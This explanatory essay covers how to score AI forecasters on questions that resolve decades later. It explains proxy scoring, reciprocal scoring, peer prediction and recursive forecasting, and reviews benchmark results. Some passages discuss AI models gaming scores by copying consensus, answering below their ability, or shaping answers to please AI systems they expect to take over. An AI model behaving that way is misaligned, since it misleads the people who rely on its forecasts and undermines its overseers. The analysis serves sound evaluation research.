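# Validating AI forecasters on questions that resolve too late to score

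## Why some forecasts cannot be scored in time

An AI forecaster is a language model that takes a question about the future and returns a probability, usually with the help of a program that makes it search the web and follow a research routine. People judge these systems much as they judge human forecasters, by waiting to see what happens and comparing the probabilities with the outcomes. This works for next month's election, but for a question about 2040 or 2050 the comparison comes too late to help anyone who has to decide now whether to believe the answer.

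In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried a question of this kind on a system built by the company FutureSearch. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely it was that the US rate of such infections would halve by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the system took five minutes, cost him eight dollars, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording.

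The three answers agree, but the agreement is hard to interpret. All three may be competent judgements, or they may all rely on the same published pessimism about cold vaccines, which FutureSearch's system cited among its reasons. In that case, the second and third answers add little to the first.

A question's resolution is the moment its answer becomes known and people can score forecasts on it. The horizon is the time between forecast and resolution. Here the horizon is about fourteen years, but anyone thinking of funding the project has to decide long before then. Forecasters are also replaced quickly. GPT-4.5 was the best language model on a leading forecasting benchmark in October 2025, but newer systems had overtaken it by the following July. A score that arrives in 2040 will describe a product that its maker withdrew years earlier. From here on, a long-range question means one that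 resolves too late for its score to inform the decision whether to trust the forecaster.

### How scoring works once the answer is known

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. To score single forecasts, researchers use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. FutureSearch's 7% will score (0.07 − 0)² = 0.0049 if infections do not halve and (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649 if they do. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 each time.

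To see why honesty pays, let q be the true probability of the event and p the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². So the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term comes from uncertainty in the world, and no report can change it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p = q, so reporting p instead of q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. If the true chance of halving infections is 20%, an answer of 7% adds 0.0169. Other proper rules give different penalties for the same gap. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for checking predicted probabilities, pairs the Brier score with the squared difference and the logarithmic score with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

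Some questions have a number for an answer, such as how many colds the average American will catch in 2040. Forecasters answer them with a probability distribution, which researchers often score with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each threshold, the distribution gives a probability that the number will fall at or below it. The CRPS is the integral of the Brier scores of those probabilities over all thresholds (*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, 2023). A lower score is again better.

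All of this holds only on average, which is a serious limitation when there are few questions. Suppose the true chance that infections halve is 20%, and one system reports 20% while another reports 7%. The second system is wrong, but it scores better whenever infections don't halve, which happens four times in five. It would take about 150 independent questions like this one for the first system's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

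Long-range outcomes do not accumulate at that rate. The best-known attempt to score 25-year forecasts is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It used judgements that political experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, about changes to national borders. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 25-year nuclear forecasts covered 42 questions, but every positive answer came from three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Pakistan tested after India did, so three is a generous count of independent events.

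The same data show why calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who gave every country the average rate of proliferation would be well calibrated but could not tell which countries were more likely to proliferate. On nuclear proliferation, Tetlock and colleagues found an average Brier score of 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for the others. They split each score into calibration and refinement, which measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. The calibration parts were almost the same, at 0.002 and 0.003, so nearly the whole gap came from refinement.

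### How well AI forecasters do on questions that resolve

On questions with short horizons the best AI systems are now roughly level with the best people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. Half of them come from templates filled with data series on matters such as conflict and inflation, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. (A few of its questions run for as long as ten years, and nobody can score those before the mid-2030s.)

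Superforecasters still led AI systems in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the lead at 0.017. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

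"Parity" somewhat overstates this result. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so the data failed to show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, and the newest models have not answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute says grows less reliable with time. The institute plans to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters were ahead on market questions by about 0.039 to 0.059. Its later *Not So Fast* objected that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, sensibly or not.

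Market prices remain hard to beat. ForecastBench's tournament gives entrants a recent market price, typically ten days old by the deadline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that, as of 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they received. None had reliably beaten it after correction for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

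The other main source is Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs contests between people and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses up to May, reports that the site's team of professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four leads was not statistically significant. Individual bots were by then close to the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* later reported that on 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, the first time one had won. Luck plays a large part in such a cup. The month before, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen had cautioned that tournament successes resemble exhibition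 results more than strict head-to-head tests. These results also cannot be merged into a single ranking because the benchmarks use different kinds of questions, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

A good record on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts about 2040. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) observes that people who practise on short questions learn habits such as expecting things to change more slowly than they seem about to, which works well over three months but may work badly over twenty years. An AI system tuned on short questions could pick up the same habit, and doing so would improve its short-range scores.

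Alexander ran into this difficulty when he asked the two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement was putting money and energy into this cause. The systems answered 1% and 2.2%. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he was briefly alarmed, then decided that the question probably lay outside what such systems are good at, and kept hoping. He may well be right, but he could not determine this from the systems' record on elections and inflation figures, and the same would have been true if they had answered 60%. A later Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists long-range skill among the field's open problems and notes that the study of 25-year forecasts covers only humans.

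### Why old forecasts give little help

Some long-range forecasts have already reached their target dates, such as predictions made in the 1960s about the year 2000. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts with horizons of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, and concluded that we can learn little from them about how fast accuracy fades as the horizon lengthens.

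Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but it specified no level of accuracy. Some precise forecasts were hard to score too. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. Muehlhauser's contractors found two sources to check it against, but their figures differed substantially, and one source counted people from the age of 15.

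Even a forecast that can be marked right or wrong may reveal little about the forecaster's skill. Older forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and being right half the time is a good result at 50% confidence but a very poor one at 90%. There was usually no simple baseline, such as extending a trend line, to show how hard the questions were. Most exercises also had no plan to check the answers, so the forecasters may not have tried hard to be accurate. Muehlhauser also commissioned a follow-up study that aimed for at least 400 checked long-range forecasts, but Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament of the 2010s, avoided most of these problems, but the bulk of its questions had horizons of one to six months.

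### What a substitute for the outcome would have to establish

When a question resolves too late, researchers have to judge the forecaster by something other than the outcome, and they have proposed many substitutes. They can score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers, extrapolate from short-range track records, or ask milestone questions, which resolve soon and seem to bear on the distant one. They can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, or have graders mark the rationale, the written reasoning that comes with a forecast. A panel of experts can review the forecast some years later, when more is known but the outcome is not. In a backtest, the forecaster predicts past events without access to later information, and some researchers train vintage models for this purpose on text written before a chosen date. Others build simulated worlds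 that can run through decades in an afternoon.

When a system does well on a substitute measure, the least one might conclude is that the measure ranks forecasters correctly, meaning that those who score better on it would also, on average, score better on the real outcomes. That is enough for a funder choosing which of two systems to consult. It does not show whether either system is good, because a forecaster who reports 30% for events with a true chance of 3% still ranks above one who reports 50%.

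A funder deciding whether a 7% chance justifies the money needs to be able to take that probability at face value. The forecaster must therefore be calibrated on long-range questions, and calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee this. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative, as the proliferation forecasts showed.

The third thing to establish is that nobody can score well without skill. Sometimes a forecaster can do so even when real outcomes are available. On ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers to market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that the model returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. It scored well because markets are usually accurate, so its score revealed little about its own forecasting ability. The problem is worse for long-range questions because nobody knows whether the consensus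 is accurate. The consensus here is the published or typical view of experts, markets and crowds at the time. Training exposes a language model to a great deal of that consensus, and the model may engage in consensus copying, which means reporting that view instead of an independent estimate. If the substitute for scoring against outcomes compares the model's answers with those of other forecasters who hold the same view, consensus copying will earn a high score whether the view is right or wrong.

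## Theory: when can forecasters be scored without an outcome?

Several schemes score a forecast against another forecast instead of the outcome. They differ mainly in which forecast they use: the crowd's average, a rival team's median, one other person's answer, or a later forecast by someone who knows more. Each scheme comes with an argument that it rewards honest forecasting, but the argument depends on an assumption about the forecasters that is hard to check on a long-range question.

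### Scoring against an estimate of the truth

The simplest approach keeps the Brier score and replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's true probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, call such an estimate a proxy and work out when it gives forecasters the right incentive. As before, q is the true probability and p the forecaster's report; let x be the proxy. If x equals q on average, the expected penalty is

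E(p − x)² = (p − q)² + Var(x).

As with the ordinary Brier score, a forecaster does best by reporting p = q. If two forecasters answer the same questions, the one closer to the true probabilities (in mean squared distance) also gets the better expected score, so the proxy preserves their ranking. The proxy can be wrong on every question as long as its errors cancel out. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for their quadratic rule.

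Suppose the proxy is off by b on average. The penalty becomes (p − q − b)² + Var(x), and the gap between the penalties of two forecasters who report p₁ and p₂ changes by −2b(p₁ − p₂). Over many questions this change averages out if the proxy's bias is unrelated to how the two forecasters differ, but not if one of them leans the same way as the proxy. Suppose again that the true chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040 is 20%, but published opinion puts it at 7%, and so does the proxy. A forecaster who reports the correct 20% gets a penalty of 0.0169, while one who copies the consensus gets zero.

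Witkowski and colleagues tested a proxy made from the forecasts themselves, using 98 questions and 426 forecasters from one season of the Good Judgment Project. They took the average forecast m and moved it away from 50% with the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. They explain this adjustment with a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, where that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Two people each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should now give 68% to heads on the next flip, but someone who knew about both flips would give 76%. If the two had watched the same flip, the average of 68% would need no adjustment. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be worked out from the forecasts alone because they are the same in both cases.

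They tested the proxy on 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common. They estimate that scoring 30 questions against the proxy identifies the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% when scoring against real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because a single outcome is noisy. These are good results, but all the questions were due to close within ten months. The strength of the push was also tuned on earlier seasons whose answers were known, and there are no earlier seasons of 25-year questions to tune it on.

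A related method, from *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), starts from a yes-or-no stand-in for the outcome and corrects for its errors. Suppose the stand-in is "no" in 20% of cases where the event happens and "yes" in 10% of cases where it does not. When the stand-in is "yes", the forecaster gets 0.9 times the score for a real yes, minus 0.2 times the score for a real no, all divided by 0.7. With a matching formula for "no", the expected score equals the score against the real outcome. This works only if the error rates are right and the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the forecaster's. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes an algorithm that estimates the error rates by comparing forecasts across many events. This comparison can identify a forecaster who often disagrees with the others, but it cannot detect an error that all of them make.

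### Two teams that predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* compares the forecasts of two groups with each other instead of with the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two independent teams, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose the method for long-range scenarios, where feedback on accuracy is slow, but acknowledge that the gains may not extend beyond a planning horizon of one to five years.

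Honest reporting can be an equilibrium here, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose everyone on team B will research the question and report their best estimate, and a member of team A has to predict the median of those estimates. If she has no reason to think that team B will err in a particular direction, and no evidence that team B lacks, her best prediction is her own best estimate of the truth. The same reasoning applies to team B.

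But the same reasoning works for any other number the teams might report. If team B is going to report the figure in a well-known article, team A should report it too. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. It is an equilibrium for all three to give any one of these answers, because anyone who departs from the common answer loses the prize.

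To remove the two lazy equilibria, the paper assumes that at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious work, that the others know someone like her is taking part, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Any answer other than 500 million then loses the prize. This argument depends on the prize being all-or-nothing. One conscientious forecaster is not enough under the payment rule that the paper recommends for actual use, which pays by distance to the median. If there are two teams of twelve and Anna's eleven colleagues all report 100 million, her answer does not move her team's median, so the members of the other team lose nothing by also reporting 100 million.

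Karger and colleagues also give a formal model in which each forecaster receives a noisy private estimate of the true number. She cares about being right, with weight a, and about being close to the average of the others, with weight c. Her best report is

(a × her estimate of the truth + c × her estimate of the others' average) / (a + c).

In this model, forecasters regard every possible number as equally likely before doing any research. A forecaster's private estimate is then her only information, so it is her best guess of both quantities, and she reports it.

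Real forecasters usually start from something they all know, such as a published figure, and this changes the result. Suppose an honest forecaster would put weight w on her own evidence and 1 − w on the published figure. She knows that the others will also stay partly with the published figure, so she moves a little closer to it than she honestly would. They do the same, which gives her a reason to move closer still. Solving for the point where this stops gives a weight on her own evidence of

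wa / (a + c(1 − w)).

With w = ½ and equal concern for truth and agreement, the weight falls from one half to one third. If agreement counts nine times as much as truth, the weight falls to one eleventh. As the concern for truth goes to zero, so does the weight, and everyone reports the published figure whatever they have found out. An AI system trained only on agreement is close to this case, since its reward doesn't depend on the truth.

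In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove a general version of this. They study games in which two players answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are. In one such game, players label pictures. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. Waggoner and Chen show that such games always have an equilibrium in which players ignore what only one of them knows and give the correct answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on.

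Karger and colleagues are aware of this problem and give the example of a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language and should ignore it if she thinks the other team has not seen it. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance is this low largely because the people's chances are independent, whereas 50 runs of one language model with the same search tool may all miss the same article.

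They also warn that forecasters may adjust their answers because they expect the other team to be biased, that forecasters may put in little effort, and that friends on opposite teams may agree on their answers in advance. Their remedies include recruiting people with good records, having judges rate the written reasoning, and keeping team membership anonymous. In their experiment with people, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on the main measure of accuracy, which suggests that forecasters need not settle into the bad equilibria in practice.

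### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. In this method, an organiser asks what a person's private evidence implies about someone else's evidence, instead of paying for agreement itself.

The coin from the proxy example shows how it works. You flip the coin in private and tell the organiser whether you saw heads or tails, and another person does the same. If you report heads, the organiser calculates that the other person's flip has a 68% chance of being heads and uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with the other person's report. If you report tails, the organiser uses 32% instead. Suppose you saw heads and the other person is honest. Your average Brier score is 0.218 if you report heads and 0.347 if you report tails. Lower scores are better, so you do better by reporting honestly.

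But you would both score better by saying "heads" every time, whatever you saw. The organiser's 68% would then always be scored against a report of heads, for a penalty of only 0.102. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium. According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), the most common remedy is to give people many similar tasks and use the statistical relationships between their answers to design payments under which uninformative reports earn less. This is of little use for a single question about 2040.

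Peer prediction also needs a common prior. Everyone must start with the same probabilities for the world and for what other people will observe, and differ only in the evidence they then receive. The organiser must also know these probabilities. If you were certain from the start that the coin favours heads, then even after seeing tails you would give the other person an 80% chance of seeing heads. You would report heads, because 68% is closer to 80% than 32% is. Experts' disagreements about the distant future are often of this kind, arising from different starting models of how the world works and not from different data.

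In 2004 Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. People score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and they also score better for predicting the distribution accurately. Suppose 20% of respondents say yes, infections will halve by 2040, while the group's (geometric) average prediction was that 10% would say so. Those who said yes score log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 for their answer. If the corresponding prediction for "no" was 90%, those who said no score log(0.80/0.90) = −0.12.

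The truth serum rewards honesty because, under a common prior, a person who holds an opinion should treat that fact as evidence that others hold it too. She therefore expects her opinion to be more common than the average respondent predicts, and so expects to do best by stating it. Unlike payment for agreement, the truth serum can reward a minority, so it gives respondents less reason to copy the consensus. It still rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not they are right. It also still assumes a common prior, though the organiser no longer needs to know it.

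*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives some support to the idea that skill at predicting peers shows skill at predicting the world. Its support comes from a lemma about proper scoring rules. If forecasters share a prior, the one with more information will on average score better on whatever quantity they are predicting. However, when that quantity is other people's opinions, the better score comes from having more information about those opinions. A language model trained on thousands of expert surveys has plenty of that information and may have no other information about the question.

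### Markets that pay against a later forecast

A rational forecaster's current probability for an event equals the expected value of her later probability. If she expects to be more confident next month, she should be more confident now.

The proof takes one line. Suppose that next month she will receive one of several pieces of news, s, each with probability P(s), and will then hold the probability P(event | s). The average of these later probabilities, weighted by how likely each piece of news is, is

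Σ P(s) × P(event | s) = P(event),

which is what she believes today. The property also holds when someone else makes the later forecast, as long as that person shares her prior, knows everything she knows, and updates correctly on whatever else they learn. So she can predict a better informed forecaster's answer by giving her own honest probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues build a prediction market on this. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with some small probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The organiser then treats the final forecast as if it were the answer and pays each earlier forecaster for having moved the market towards it. If the final probability is r, a forecaster who moved the market from p₀ to p₁ receives

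r log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Someone who moves the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the final forecast is 25% and loses 0.037 if it is 10%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

The flat fee addresses an incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster wants to match the final forecast, but she also earns more if that forecast is confident, so she may exaggerate to push later forecasters towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this incentive weakens as more people with independent evidence forecast after her. They derive a bound on the difference between her honest probability and the final forecast she expects, and the bound shrinks by a constant factor with each additional forecaster. The number of forecasters needed depends mostly on how informative each person's evidence is. Suppose every possible piece of evidence has at least a 10% chance of turning up,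 whether or not the event will happen. To bring the difference within one percentage point, the formula then requires 52 later forecasters if their evidence is weak (0.1 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1) and 8 if it is fairly strong (0.5). Anyone with fewer than the required number of forecasters after her receives the flat fee.

Under the paper's assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium. Uninformative equilibria also exist, but forecasters earn nothing in them, because repeating the previous forecast doesn't move the market. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, where a team of copiers can earn the full prize.

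The assumptions are demanding, however. Forecasters must be rational and indifferent to risk, share a common prior, and hold informative private evidence that others can infer from changes in their probabilities. Their evidence must also be independent given the outcome. For a market on infections in 2040, this means that if we already knew infections would halve, learning one forecaster's evidence would tell us nothing more about another's. Forecasters who have read the same review article about cold vaccines break this condition. If the article is wrong, the last forecaster's probability will reflect the same error as everyone else's, and the market will pay people for having moved towards it. The whole market may run within a week in 2026, so the last forecaster knows more than the first only from having seen more opinions.

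Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same independence condition to guarantee honesty. But an ordinary market corrects itself once the outcome is known, even if its traders shared an error until then. The paper contains no experiment, and Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Recursive forecasting

An earlier discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Higher order forecasts*, raised the idea of paying people over time when later aggregates agree with their earlier forecasts. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adapts this idea to AI models that optimise only for rewards they will receive soon. In Arun's hypothetical example, a model in 2032 makes excellent forecasts for the next two weeks, but its three-month forecast of an election is polished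 and wrong. The model could have done better, but in training it had only ever received rewards soon after answering, and for distant questions those rewards were based on a grader's immediate impression of the answer.

The proposal replaces one long-range forecast with a chain of short-range ones. For an election on 7 November, developers ask the model in August what it will predict in September about its October forecast. In September they ask what it will forecast in October, and in October they ask who will win. They score each answer against the next, and the October answer against the result.

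A small example shows why the model should give its honest probability every time. Suppose the news in September is equally likely to be good or bad for a candidate. After good news, her chance of winning as of October will be either 90% or 50%, with equal probability, so the right forecast in September is 70%. After bad news, it will be 50% with probability one quarter and 10% with probability three quarters, so the right forecast is 20%. In August, the best prediction of the September forecast is therefore 45%, halfway between 70% and 20%. Averaging her October chances over all four paths, weighted by the probability of each path, also gives 45%. The model therefore arrives at the probability that she wins by predicting only its own next forecast.

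If the news is good both times and she wins, the scores are as follows.

| Month | Forecast | Compared with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 45% | September forecast, 70% | 0.0625 |
| September | 70% | October forecast, 90% | 0.0400 |
| October | 90% | She wins, 100% | 0.0100 |

The August forecast has the largest error even though it was exactly right given the information available to the model. An August forecast of 60% would have had a smaller error on this path, 0.01, but a higher expected error, 0.085 instead of 0.0625.

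The scheme closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training AI systems on tasks where the reward comes late. A game-playing program, for example, can estimate its chance of winning from each position and adjust every estimate towards the next one without waiting for the game to end. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the estimate in the current state, V(s′) is the estimate in the next state, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on later rewards and α is the size of the adjustment. In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September forecast, r is zero because nothing has resolved yet, and γ is 1. With α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 45% to 47.5%. Arun sees the difference mainly as one of purpose. Temporal-difference learning makes a system more capable, while recursive forecasting is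 meant to give a capable model a reason to try. It might therefore work to some extent before any training, if the model understands the set-up and believes that the developers will follow through.

Temporal-difference learning also has the advantage that a program finishes many games, so information about wins and losses spreads back from the last positions to the earlier ones. In a chain of fourteen yearly forecasts about 2040 that starts in 2026, only the last forecast, made in 2039, is scored against the outcome. Until then, a model that answers 30% every year gets a perfect score. Arun acknowledges that without a true final outcome the model could predict anything, as long as its later forecasts agreed. Developers must also keep control of the reward until the end. If the question is whether AI systems will take over, the model may expect those systems to give the final reward and answer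 to please them.

Biases can also build up along the chain. Suppose the model is biased towards optimism and adds three percentage points to each forecast. The October forecast is then three points too high. In September the model correctly predicts the October forecast and adds another three points, so its forecast is six points too high, and by August the excess is nine points. Over fourteen yearly links it would reach 42 points. Arun notes that the bias grows linearly if the model expects to be scored with the Brier rule, and exponentially if it expects the logarithmic rule.

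As Arun argues, training can correct such a bias because every link produces an error that developers can measure. But they would need many questions to detect it. In the election example, the forecast moves by 25 points between August and September for good reasons. With movements of that size, developers would need nearly 300 independent questions for a three-point bias to reach twice the standard error.

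A forecast can also bring about the thing it predicts. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules for releasing new systems. The model predicts that most will speed up, each company decides that waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true. Every forecast in the chain may then score well, including the last. This problem affects all forecasting that people act on, but it is worse when the forecaster is rewarded for being right and has some choice about which self-fulfilling forecast to make.

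A reader of Arun's post on the forum LessWrong asked why developers don't train models on events that happened after their training data ends, since those answers are already known. If the training data ended early enough, this could provide outcomes for questions spanning several years, but not the fourteen that the question about colds requires.

### Why forecasters would settle on the truth

Payments based only on forecasts cannot reflect anything the forecasts leave out. Forecasters in two worlds might read the same articles and all answer 7%, even though the true chance is 7% in one world and 20% in the other, for reasons nobody has noticed. Any rule that uses only their forecasts would pay the same amounts in both worlds. A chain of recursive forecasts would distinguish the worlds only once it reached the outcome, and even then only over many questions of the same kind.

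Waggoner and Chen prove that no mechanism without verification can guarantee eliciting more than common knowledge unless it restricts the information players may have. They also show that uninformative equilibria are virtually impossible to avoid. Srinivasan and colleagues obtain stronger results by assuming a common prior and independent evidence, and Karger and colleagues by assuming that some forecasters will do the work regardless of the reward. These assumptions may be reasonable for a carefully chosen group of people, but a high score does not confirm them.

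Forecasters could coordinate on the truth because honest forecasters don't need to predict what others will say, and people who cannot communicate may find it hard to coordinate on anything else. This depends on what else they have in common. Strangers estimating an obscure quantity may have only the truth to aim for, but when a question has a well-known published answer, they can all report that instead with much less effort.

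Copying can improve a forecaster's score even when outcomes are available. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider sites that score each forecaster relative to the average score of the others. If two people say 10% and 30%, a newcomer who says 20% beats their average Brier score by 0.01 whether or not the event happens. The newcomer doesn't need to know anything about the question, because averaging cancels some of the others' errors. Someone who knows more can still outscore the newcomer once the outcome is known, but not if forecasts are compared only with the average forecast, because 20% then gets a perfect score.

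## Experiments with people who predict each other's forecasts

Theory cannot settle whether people who are paid for agreeing with each other will research a question or look for an easy common answer, so Karger and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, every question had an outcome within weeks, so they could check the answers. In the second, forecasters estimated how many lives various pandemic policies would save, which could not be checked against any outcome.

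### Questions with an outcome

In June 2021 the researchers recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a site for online studies. They kept 1,284 after dropping those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. The ten questions were about 30 June, less than four weeks away, and covered Covid cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants estimated the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. They had a link to past data and could spend up to five minutes on research.

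The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores against the real outcomes would win $100 each. In another, the same prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters answering the same questions. The third group received no score, and a lottery decided who won its prizes. The researchers asked this group to answer as if a friend had asked for their opinion.

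The main measure of accuracy was the squared distance between a person's middle number and the outcome. A second measure used the squared distances for all five numbers. The researchers put both on a scale where the unscored group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower is better. The table gives the median person in each group. (The unscored group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasts pull its average up.)

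| Group | People | Middle number | All five numbers | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both kinds of scoring improved median accuracy by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. Scoring against superforecasters clearly beat no scoring (p = 0.001). It did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). It could still lead to moderately less accurate forecasts than scoring on outcomes, since the deficit in mean accuracy is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.07.

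On all five numbers, people scored against outcomes did better than people scored against superforecasters (p = 0.03). But this measure rewards overconfidence, since a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the same number five times. The typical range from the group scored against outcomes was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two, so some of its lead may come from the way the measure rewards narrow ranges.

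The design was also only half reciprocal. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel instead of splitting into two groups that predicted each other's. They therefore had no reason to guess what other ordinary participants would say. The researchers also told them that superforecasters are known to be very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. This advice may have affected the results as much as the prize did.

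Participants seem to have known little about the panel beyond this. On seven of the ten questions, the median answer from the group trying to match the superforecasters was further from the superforecasters' median than the median answer from the group trying to match reality. The differences are small and may be noise, but they fit the idea that people aimed for the truth because they had no better way to predict the panel. Someone who had read thousands of superforecasters' answers might have had a better way to predict it.

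### Questions without an outcome

For the second experiment, held in August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of twelve people with excellent forecasting records. The final sample included 22 of them. For two weeks the teams forecast how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021. They also forecast how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies, such as a mask mandate, or either of two bundles of policies. Everyone worked alone for the first four days and could then discuss the questions with their own team, but the teams had no contact with each other. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median.

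The policies had to start immediately because ordinary conditional forecasts mix a policy's effect with the conditions that lead governments to adopt it. Governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is bad, so forecasts of deaths with and without a mask mandate may make the mandate appear to increase deaths. Assuming that the policy starts now, with everything else unchanged, isolates its effect. However, it also makes the question impossible to resolve, because nobody will observe the same epidemic both with and without the policy.

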